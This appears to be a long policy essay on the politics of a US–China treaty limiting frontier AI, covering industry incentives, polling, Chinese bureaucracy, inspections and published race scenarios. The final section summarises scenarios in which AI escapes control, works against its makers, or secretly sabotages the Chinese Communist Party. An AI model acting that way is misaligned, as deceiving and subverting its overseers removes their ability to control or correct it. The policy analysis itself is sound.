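Suppose customers will pay $400 billion for today's models. The leading company receives half of this, or $200 billion, and a rival receives a fifth, or $80 billion. A new generation of models would enlarge the market to $500 billion but cost each company $100 billion to train. Because the rival would have a good chance of catching up, each company expects 40 per cent of the new market, or $200 billion, which leaves $100 billion after training costs. The leader would therefore prefer a rule that stopped both from training, and the rival would prefer to go ahead.

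The leader would also prefer to go ahead if the new models would enlarge the market to more than $750 billion. A rule binding every firm therefore suits the leaders only if they expect the next models to bring in modest revenue compared with the cost of building them, or if they fear the models would be dangerous. Companies that have told investors to expect enormous growth would find it awkward to give the first reason.

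Ferguson's suspicion that safety rules could protect incumbents is a reasonable warning about how to write them, but it does not explain the split very well. OpenAI is also a leader, yet its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2026. Anthropic's position may come from its founders' beliefs. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 partly because they worried about safety, long before it had a lead to protect. Support for rules that weaken a company's own advantage, such as limits on models it already sells, would be better evidence of sincerity.

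The companies would also have trouble slowing down together without the government's help, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Congress or the FTC could give them permission, but an FTC chairman who thinks they want protection from competition may be reluctant.

### What employees can do

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so they could lose a lot of money if an agreement reduced the companies' value. Some have asked for restraint anyway. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, though he considered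 the risk from present models low. These warnings are more credible because they go against the speakers' financial interests. But worried employees are also more likely to speak up than their colleagues.

Employees cannot vote on a treaty, but they can influence their employers, who need them. Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. That is the clearest case in 2026 of staff changing an executive's political spending. It involved only one donor, though, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October.

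### The White House accord of 29 September

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX) chose a one-page voluntary accord. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members to review the results. The controls should detect dangers such as help with biological weapons and prevent models from breaking into other computer systems.

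The accord does not limit the size or speed of training and has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises it as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The accord let the president respond to voters who wanted action and still avoid restricting an industry he supports. It also let the companies argue that Congress did not need to legislate.

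The two sides have since added deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then too. A government group that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force should report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time.

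If the companies meet these dates, the accord could make an international agreement slightly easier, since auditors would gain experience examining frontier models. But the companies hire the auditors, and China has no reason to trust their findings. The accord could also delay stronger rules if legislators wait to see whether it works. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time of the signing that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force, but the December announcement contained only voluntary ones.

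### What voters want

An agreement would trade some growth for safety. It might also delay medical advances and slow job losses. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's November exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

Polls about limiting AI get very different answers depending on the alternatives they offer. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey that asked only whether to pause. Data for Progress asked about the Sanders–Casar bill. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, first defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in *Majorities of Republicans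 and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave people the arguments on both sides before asking about a treaty on autonomous weapons.

| Poll | People asked | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
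| The same poll | 1,007 likely voters | The same ban, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI until rules exist, and ban superintelligence permanently | Support 68%, oppose 25% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | When developers should build superhuman AI | Never, or only once proven safe and controllable 64%; at a normal or faster pace 16% |
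| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | 1,202 adults | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it | In favour 74% |

Support for a ban is 63 per cent when the alternative is no rules at all, but 21 per cent when the alternative is safety standards. Many people who tell pollsters they want a ban may therefore want oversight of AI more than a ban itself. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for tighter control of AI, which is a reason to read their poll questions carefully. But the Maryland researchers, who asked experts on each side to review their material, also found large majorities for regulation.

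Only the Maryland poll included a question about a binding treaty, and that question concerned weapons, not the training of advanced models. The AI Policy Institute found 55 per cent in favour of coordinating safety standards with allies, which do not include China, and 26 per cent against. None of these results shows how many Americans would accept Chinese inspectors in an American data centre.

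*Will AI harm humans?*, a September CBS News poll of 2,051 adults, found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it, but most also said the United States must develop it faster than China. An agreement could in principle satisfy both preferences if it slowed both countries and preserved the American lead. China might refuse to sign such an agreement because it would preserve that lead.

Officials and the public seem to rank their aims differently. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. Trump's 2025 plan, however, made dominance in the AI race its main goal. The Maryland poll found 74 per cent in favour of a treaty that the US government opposed. Support had fallen from 81 per cent a year earlier, so the majority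 may not last.

Bryson Gillette's survey allows a rare direct comparison between people in the industry and other respondents. Among those who worked on AI or machine learning, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, the highest share reported for any group. The same workers gave their strongest support to heavily regulated development, so many of them must have supported both. This group was probably small, and few of its members are likely to have worked at the leading companies.

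Public opinion matters for an agreement only if voters act on it. They have begun to act on their concerns about data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict in 2026. But someone who objects to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills may not care about superintelligence, and would be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere.

### Does talk of a race with China serve domestic interests?

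American opponents of regulation often say that rules would let China win. In 2025 industry groups used this argument to support a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. One advertising campaign used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". The proposal would have blocked many state laws that had little to do with national security, including rules on how companies use AI in hiring. In this case the argument served companies that wanted fewer rules. The Senate nevertheless voted 99–1 to drop the proposal.

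An argument can serve somebody's interests and still be correct. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has no evident partisan reason to help Trump, yet he has also warned that if the United States falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind "everywhere". Chinese developers are close to the frontier, and Anthropic has reported that three of them used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic would benefit commercially if the government stopped this, but that does not make the report false. A government that must defend Taiwan's neighbours and its own computer networks has good reason to worry about a rival with better AI.

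Arbel and Tokson think the threat is real, but they don't think countries are in a race, because there is no finish line at which one of them wins. Knowledge also spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, and that superintelligence might bring an enormous advantage. But they argue that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless.

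The point about copying could support either side. If Chinese firms advance mainly by learning from American ones, an American slowdown would slow both countries, and the United States would lose little. But if Chinese firms could make the same discoveries themselves, the United States would lose its lead within months unless an agreement also bound China.

American chip policy is one test of how consistently officials apply the argument. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that considered the race decisive would seem unlikely to sell its rival the equipment, though supporters say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Commerce Department's decision in November 2026 to tighten its rules on remote access to chips seems more consistent with the argument. Commercial and security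 aims probably both shape the policy.

Voters have long been less keen on the AI race than their leaders. In a 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans, described in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, a majority rejected each of five versions of the argument for beating China. In a 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, reported in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 50 per cent wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23 per cent wanted it to build such systems as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Policy Institute commissioned both polls. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey with no such sponsor, found that 43 per cent of 3,488 adults called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The share was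 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats, so a Republican president who gave up the lead would disappoint his own supporters most.

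## Who gains and who loses from an AI agreement in China

American companies, legislators and voters argue over AI limits in public, so outsiders can see roughly who would fight an agreement, but Chinese officials settle most of their disagreements in private. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that scholars have to infer what Chinese officials intend from public messages and successive revisions of the rules. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also draws on conversations with people who advise the Chinese government.

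Official statements and private conversations can give very different impressions. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called his essay "fearmongering" and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) points out that the official reaction was mainly to what Amodei said about China. He had also asked Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports and to stop Chinese firms from copying American models. Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection among Chinese technologists and policy experts. Many doubted Amodei's motives or thought his plan unworkable, but some influential advisers said in conversation that they were increasingly worried about frontier AI and interested in slowing it. Those advisers may not be typical, since people who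 discuss AI risk with American researchers probably take it more seriously than colleagues who don't.

### Who decides in Beijing

Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, so no agreement could go ahead without him. In selectorate theory, he would count as a leader with a small winning coalition, though outsiders cannot tell how much he needs the consent of other senior officials.

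In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview from May 2026, Sheehan said that China's leadership had put AI safety on its agenda but had not made up its mind about it. Some of his contacts told him that officials saw Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, as one more cyber problem, while others said it had shaken them. Xi has since given AI more of his time. In July he attended China's main AI conference for the first time, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. Even if his remark to Trump in November about keeping AI under human control was sincere, he could still reject any particular limit.

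The main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. A standards committee linked to it, TC260, publishes guidelines on AI risks. Sheehan says the 2024 edition contained very little about safety, while the 2025 edition gave much more space to misuse, loss of human control and job losses. The third edition, published in September 2026, added autonomous agents, cyberattacks and the still hypothetical case of a system that improves itself, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. TC260 has also created a working group on AI safety, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* takes as a sign that national standards may come faster.

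Regulators could gain from an agreement, because somebody would have to license and inspect data centres. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC already uses the guidelines to keep its influence over AI policy, though this is an outsider's reading of the bureaucracy. Officials who want more authority may still think the danger is small. The CAC's chief engineer, Sun Weimin, has called large models overhyped, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In a report described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon.

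Outsiders know least about the armed forces. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and commanders presumably want the weapons to fight it. They would benefit from limits on American systems but dislike limits on their own. In 2024 Xi agreed with Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), contains no such promise about other military uses of AI. Xi has removed many senior generals since 2023, and most of their successors probably won't resist him openly, though they could still alarm him with advice about what an inspector might see.

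Provincial and city governments would have to carry out much of an AI agreement, though they would not negotiate it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), describes how DeepSeek's success led national leaders to encourage local governments to speed up the use of AI. Under a cap on training, some of these governments would lose data centres, investment and a famous local company.

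Chinese AI companies disagree about what they are trying to build. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript described in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). But Sixth Tone reported that many companies at July's AI conference seemed more interested in making AI cheaper to run than in building the most powerful models. A cap on the largest training runs would do these companies little harm. It might even leave DeepSeek room to grow if negotiators set it at the level of the best American models, because Chinese developers could catch up with those models before reaching the cap.

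Chinese chipmakers could lose in two ways. A cap would reduce demand for their chips, and if the United States relaxed its export controls in return for China's agreement, their customers might switch to Nvidia.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments similar to those that developers elsewhere had made. DeepSeek did not join a second, slightly broader round in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Sheehan says Chinese developers test for the most serious risks much less thoroughly than American ones, partly because they already put so much effort into complying with government rules. Martin Chorzempa, an economist quoted by Thompson, thinks Chinese developers expect to use American work on alignment and security. If so, they have less reason to make sacrifices for an agreement to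 avoid those dangers.

Companies have no vote, but Sheehan told the Center for Humane Technology that many people contribute ideas to the political system, and that some develop AI without much official guidance. Scientists are among those who could change the leadership's view. According to a Jewish World Review column citing Concordia AI, the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gathers Chinese warnings about AI, including one that it could eventually cause human extinction, but because it collects only promising statements, it cannot show how common such views are among people with power.

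### What the leadership wants from AI

Chinese leaders have several aims for AI, and most could give them reasons either to support or to oppose an agreement. The aims in the table come from official texts and statements, while the reasons beside them are inferences.

| Aim | Reason to sign | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | A cap on the largest models could leave ordinary business uses alone and slow job losses | Companies might miss the most profitable advances |
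| Technological self-reliance | A pause would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up | The terms might preserve the American lead |
| Military strength | The United States could not gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence | Limits and inspections could weaken China's own forces |
| Social control | Fewer powerful systems would be available to opponents | Foreigners might learn how the police use AI |
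| Human and Party control of AI | No Chinese or American system could escape its makers | The Party might prefer to rely on its own regulators |

Growth is the best documented of these aims. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through the economy. It set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Sheehan says Xi sees AI as a way to make many industries more productive, whereas Americans tend to judge each advance by how close it brings them to AGI. This focus on productivity favours an agreement limited to superintelligence, since most of AI Plus could go ahead without it. Officials who follow the slogan "not developing AI is the greatest insecurity", quoted in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), would find a broad pause much harder to accept.

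Growth also hurts the Party politically if it comes with unemployment. Sheehan finds in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that concern about AI replacing workers has risen sharply over the past two years and that, as far as outsiders can tell, even senior officials have become more concerned. The Party also worries about the public's anxiety itself, which could lead workers to protest. But it could use domestic rules to slow the replacement of workers, without an agreement with the United States.

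Beijing has already shown that it will accept slower progress in AI to become more self-reliant. Julian Gewirtz, who advised Biden on China, told ChinaTalk that Chinese regulators had stopped AI companies from buying Nvidia chips they wanted, because the purchases would give the United States leverage. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also describes incentives for policymakers to work towards a chip supply chain that does not depend on foreigners. A government determined to win an AI race quickly would have let its companies buy the best chips. The same policy would make Beijing wary of any agreement enforced through American-designed hardware.

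China might gain more than the United States from a pause, if its computing power kept growing in the meantime. In Gan's model, a longer pause shortens the time a country that starts behind needs to catch up. Chinese commentators nevertheless tend to fear that a pause would favour the United States. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua says American companies want others to slow down "while they keep running". Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai also question Anthropic's motives, but they note that its proposal depends on verification and on the participation of both countries. Objections to the terms are easier to meet than a refusal to slow down at all, provided officials are sincere, but an official who wanted to protect a favoured company would also have reason to blame the terms.

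The aim of control is the most closely linked to regime security and the easiest to misunderstand. China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, warns that the state's idea of safe AI is in some ways unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Chinese regulators can call a model safe partly because it repeats the Party's version of history. Two governments could therefore both promise "safe and controllable" AI but mean different things. A limit on training avoids this problem because it does not require them to agree on what "safe" means.

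Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leadership has moved back and forth between prioritizing control and growth since 2017, depending on how it judges the country's economy and technological position. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a weak economy and worry about falling behind pushed policy towards growth. If this pattern continues, Beijing may be more willing to accept limits as it gains confidence. Amodei's strategy, which relies on a large American lead to make China cooperate, could then make it less willing to do so. But confidence after DeepSeek's success also led Chinese leaders to push for faster adoption, so the link between confidence and accepting limits is at best a tendency.

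Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that a binding agreement with "real teeth" is "probably not possible right now". He proposes that each government make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and that the two share methods of testing for dangerous abilities. He also warns Washington not to relax chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, because officials who do safety work as a concession will do it badly. This is a good reason not to trade chip controls for promises that nobody can check. It applies less to a cap on training, because inspectors would only need to know what a company had done, regardless of how much it cared about safety.

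### Why Beijing might sign and local officials might protect the companies

If Xi signed an agreement and wanted China to comply, he would face a principal–agent problem. The central government (the principal) would rely on local officials (the agents), who have different interests and know more about what is happening. Beijing would get the diplomatic benefits of compliance, while a city that closed a laboratory would lose jobs and prestige.

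*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for preventing superintelligence, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It relies on national regulators who are independent of politics and can revoke licences or shut down projects. A 2025 red-team exercise on how the plan could fail in China concluded that such independence was unrealistic in a one-party state. Companies, city leaders and ministries can all put pressure on a regulator who answers to the Party. Local officials who see an AI laboratory as their regional champion might delay an inspection or pass on a reassuring report. No AI agreement exists, so nobody has observed this happening under one, but Beijing has often had the same trouble with other policies.

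In a hypothetical case, protecting a company adds 2 points to an official's career prospects and being caught subtracts 10. The official would then protect the company as long as the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent. Beijing can change that decision by punishing officials more harshly, catching them more often, or reducing the 2 points by rewarding growth less heavily.

The exercise illustrated this with air pollution. After Beijing announced a clean-air plan in 2013, some local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, interfered with monitors and delayed enforcement. From 2016 the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities, and officials began to take the targets more seriously.

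Academic research supports the first half of this story more firmly than the second. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues (2022) studied China's switch to automatic air-quality reporting, which took the readings out of local control. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The air had not suddenly become dirtier, so the earlier figures must have been too low.

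The air then became much cleaner. Qiang Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that the average Chinese person's exposure to fine particles fell from 61.8 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 42.0 in 2017. They attributed most of the improvement to stricter industrial standards, better boilers, cleaner household fuel and the closure of outdated factories. Central inspectors probably made local governments apply these measures more strictly, but they arrived during a much larger campaign, so they were not responsible for all of the improvement.

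A study of rivers shows the limits of this kind of supervision. Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang (2020) compared polluting factories just upstream of water-quality stations with those just downstream, whose pollution the stations could not detect. The upstream factories were about 24 per cent less productive, apparently because local officials regulated much more strictly where Beijing could measure the pollution.

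A single violation would matter more under an AI agreement than under a pollution target, because one factory that cheats barely changes the national average, while one secret project could be enough to build the system that the agreement forbids. Suppose five provinces have data centres large enough for such a project, and each province is 90 per cent likely to comply. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is only 59 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, each province would have to be about 98 per cent likely to comply.

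Under an AI agreement, Beijing would need to watch only a few very large data centres, whereas air pollution comes from thousands of factories and millions of household stoves. Central inspectors could therefore visit each data centre often and would not have to rely on provincial reports.

Washington might be unable to tell whether a violation came from a city government or from the national leadership. Putnam's term for a local violation that Beijing had tried to prevent is involuntary defection. If American officials assumed that the national leadership was responsible, they might restart the AI race over a violation that Beijing would have corrected. An agreement could reduce this danger by giving governments a short period to report and stop a violation without penalty, though a dishonest government could use the rule to excuse a project that inspectors were about to find.

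### Does a one-party state keep its promises more easily?

A Chinese leader who wanted an agreement would have fewer people to persuade than an American president. China's legislature formally ratifies important treaties but does not act as an independent check on the Party, and the country has no opposition party that could reverse the policy.

The state also has more direct power over AI companies. Developers must register many of their models and let regulators test them. Sheehan says China has built the world's most detailed AI rules without dramatically slowing innovation. When Beijing decided in 2020 that the financial company Ant had grown too independent, regulators stopped its share sale two days before trading was due to start, and a crackdown on other technology companies followed. Party committees inside companies give the leadership another way to pass on instructions. If Xi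 decided to enforce a cap, company lawyers could do much less to delay him than they could to delay an American president.

But power over companies does not guarantee steady enforcement. Chinese regulators often work in campaigns, enforcing rules strictly while a problem has the leadership's attention and less strictly afterwards. In November 2014 the government closed factories and kept cars off the roads to clear Beijing's skies for a summit, and the smog returned after the visitors left. A cap on AI would need the same level of attention for years.

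China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have worked there since the late 1980s, alongside Chinese agencies within Party-led ministries. The arrangement has lasted through several changes of leader, even though China's regulator is not independent in the Western sense. International inspectors also visit Chinese chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both examples count against the view that the Party will never admit foreign inspectors.

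But the nuclear arrangement requires very little of China. As one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and its weapons programme is off limits. An AI agreement would have to cover the country's most advanced computing, including sites it would rather not offer. China also used to report its civilian plutonium holdings to the IAEA voluntarily each year, but it has published no figures for any year after 2016. The civil nuclear case therefore shows that Chinese agencies can work competently with foreign inspectors at sites Beijing has chosen, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would act at the sites that matter most for an AI agreement.

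China's one-party state could sign an agreement easily because few people could block it, but that also makes its promise less reliable. An American president can leave a treaty without the Senate's consent, but may still have to get laws repealed and face opposition from companies, courts and journalists. Xi would face much less resistance to leaving, and his successor might not feel bound by an agreement that Xi alone had made. Chinese employees and reporters who revealed a violation would also take a much greater risk than their American counterparts. Beijing could have less reason to comply once it made enough advanced chips at home to do without foreign suppliers. Foreign governments would therefore need stronger inspections to rely on China's commitment.

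### What foreign inspectors would cost the Party

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, would have the United States and China lead a group of countries, and would support each of the two in checking compliance for itself. Chinese officials would therefore have to let the United States gather information in China.

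Inspectors would be very unwelcome to China's leaders. Gewirtz says the Party under Xi plans for worst cases more than any other regime he can think of and believes that hostile forces are out to get it. Sheehan adds that it usually has the United States in mind. In 2023 China widened its anti-espionage law to cover more kinds of documents and data, so inspectors would need exemptions for work that might otherwise land them in prison.

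Inspections could reveal military information. Companies that serve ordinary customers may also work for the armed forces or the police, and an inspector who learned what a data centre was running could learn about both kinds of work. An inventory of chips would also show how far China was from self-reliance, and perhaps which companies had obtained American chips despite the export controls. The United States could use that knowledge to tighten the controls. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of exploitation prevents arms control agreements.

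Other harms would fall on the Party more than on the country. If foreign inspectors could enter a building over the objections of its Party committee, Chinese citizens would see that somebody else had authority there. The inspectors might also find records of censorship and surveillance that would embarrass the leadership abroad. The search for the origins of Covid-19 shows how Beijing can react when an investigation threatens its reputation. It let a team convened by the World Health Organization visit Wuhan in early 2021, but team members complained that they could not get raw data on early patients. That July, China rejected a plan for a second phase that included audits of laboratories. A full investigation might have helped the public prepare for the next pandemic, whatever it found, but the political damage from a bad finding would have fallen mainly on officials.

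Negotiators could reduce these drawbacks. Inspectors might come from countries that Beijing trusts more than it trusts the United States, and chips like those Aarne and Petrie study could report how much training was under way without revealing what the models were for. Mutual inspections would also give the Party regular access to the largest American data centres, which its intelligence services cannot easily provide.

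## What AI scenarios assume about governments

An AI agreement would divide politicians, companies and officials in both the United States and China, but the best-known scenarios of an AI race mostly treat each government as a single decision-maker. These scenarios describe, step by step, how AI might develop and how people might respond. Their writers have to choose who makes each decision, and that choice can determine whether a scenario ends in a treaty or a war.

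### Superpowers and middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Alex Amadori and three co-authors from ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, models what would happen if no international agreement stopped countries from building dangerous AI. It divides countries into superpowers, which can compete to build the most advanced systems, and middle powers, which cannot compete and have no reliable way to deter the superpowers from trying.

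The model concentrates on a future in which AI does most of the work of improving AI. A country's military strength would then depend on how good its best system was at AI research. To see how a lead could widen, suppose that a system at level 1 improves by 10 per cent a year, one at level 2 by 20 per cent, and so on (these numbers are invented). After three years, a country that started at level 2 would be about 2.8 times as advanced as a rival that started at level 1. A larger army or cleverer diplomats would matter less and less, so the model treats access to AI as more important than anything else.

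The race ends in one of three ways. One superpower may come to dominate the world permanently. A superpower that is about to lose may attack its rival's AI programme and start a major war. Or someone may lose control of a powerful AI system, which could cause human extinction.

Middle powers can do little to affect the result of the race. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to define which step in AI research would trigger an attack, and it could not carry out the threat gradually. The remaining option is to join one superpower and hope for the best, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". That superpower would have to win the race, avoid a war,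 keep control of its AI and then respect its ally's independence. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance, independent of the others, the wager would succeed only 24 per cent of the time.

The argument about research speed is more useful for explaining who would win a race than who would decide to enter one. Even if AI completely determined the balance of power, a president might care more about donors or an election. The paper discusses domestic politics mainly as something AI could damage. If progress stalled at a lower level, for instance, mass unemployment could concentrate power in a few hands and AI propaganda could mislead voters. The paper says much less about how domestic politics might affect a government's decision to race.

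Experts also dispute the premise that the first country to build advanced AI would overpower everyone else. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls this the "dominance doctrine" and lists it as one of three main expert views. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* leaves the question more open. Its five scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop it, and each has two possible endings.

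### From *AI 2027* to *AI 2040*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. A whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest model is working against its makers, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using the model and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows development and OpenBrain builds a safer system, which leaves a few people with enormous power.

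In the second ending, the United States and China also make a deal, but China's AI secretly betrays the Communist Party and later sabotages the Party's attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests. A Chinese leader who found this plausible would have a personal reason to limit AI, whatever he thought about the danger to the public.

AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", came out in July 2026. It is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without action by the American and Chinese governments, but they delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

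In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander describes the politics of a scenario to which he contributed some of the text. Several alarming advances convince the American government that it is losing control, but its analysts warn that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. The president therefore proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears and because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The two countries locate nearly all the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that each side can inspect, and together raise a shared limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

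Two other features of the deal matter for domestic politics. AI companies would have to publish their research methods, so competitors in both countries could catch up. Each country would also build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own chips to stop its rival from taking them.

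| Scenario | Who decides | Who can object | Do leaders change? | What changes a government's course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* | Each superpower as a whole | Rival superpowers, by attacking | Individual leaders play no part | Realising that it is about to lose |
| *AI 2027* | A committee of officials and executives, under the president | Employees and the press | The US vice-president becomes president; in one ending the Communist Party faces an uprising | Leaked evidence that the AI is dangerous |
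| Plan A | The American president and Xi Jinping | AI companies and regulators | The United States has a new president by 2029; Xi is still in charge in 2031 | Several alarming advances in AI |

Plan A does include disagreements within countries. In a scene set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators think the method is too dangerous. The two presidents settle the dispute, threatening and yelling at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. The scene assumes that Xi, who would be in his late seventies by then, can still speak for China.

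### What are the odds?

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's authors individually gave it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also estimated that the agreement, once in force, would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo recorded in late July, give a range of 5 to 20 per cent for "Plan A (or something like it)". Their figures may be higher because they include similar plans, though Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

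Going by the figures Friedman reports, governments have only about a 2 to 8 per cent chance of adopting Plan A and keeping it in good order for ten years. The plan could still be worth attempting if the alternatives are worse, but with odds this low, nobody should treat the scenario as evidence that Washington and Beijing would agree.

The 48 per cent chance of collapse may even be too low. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 to reach its tenth year. If each election had a 28 per cent chance of producing a president who abandoned the deal, the elections alone would give a 48 per cent chance of collapse. This calculation leaves out the risks from a new Chinese leader, a war over Taiwan and any technical failure.

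Alexander's own precedents illustrate the danger. New START lasted until 2026, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after a change of president. Inspectors' inability to detect cheating was not the main problem in either case.

### Friedman's objection

Friedman thinks Plan A gives each country the strengths of both political systems. Under the plan, the American president can suddenly direct private companies as Beijing might, while China becomes as open to outside auditors as the United States. Frightening either government would not give it the abilities it lacks. An American president would still need Congress to pass laws and provide money, and would face lawsuits from companies whose data centres the plan reorganised. China can direct industry more easily, but it is badly suited to disclosing military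 projects honestly or limiting the Party's discretion.

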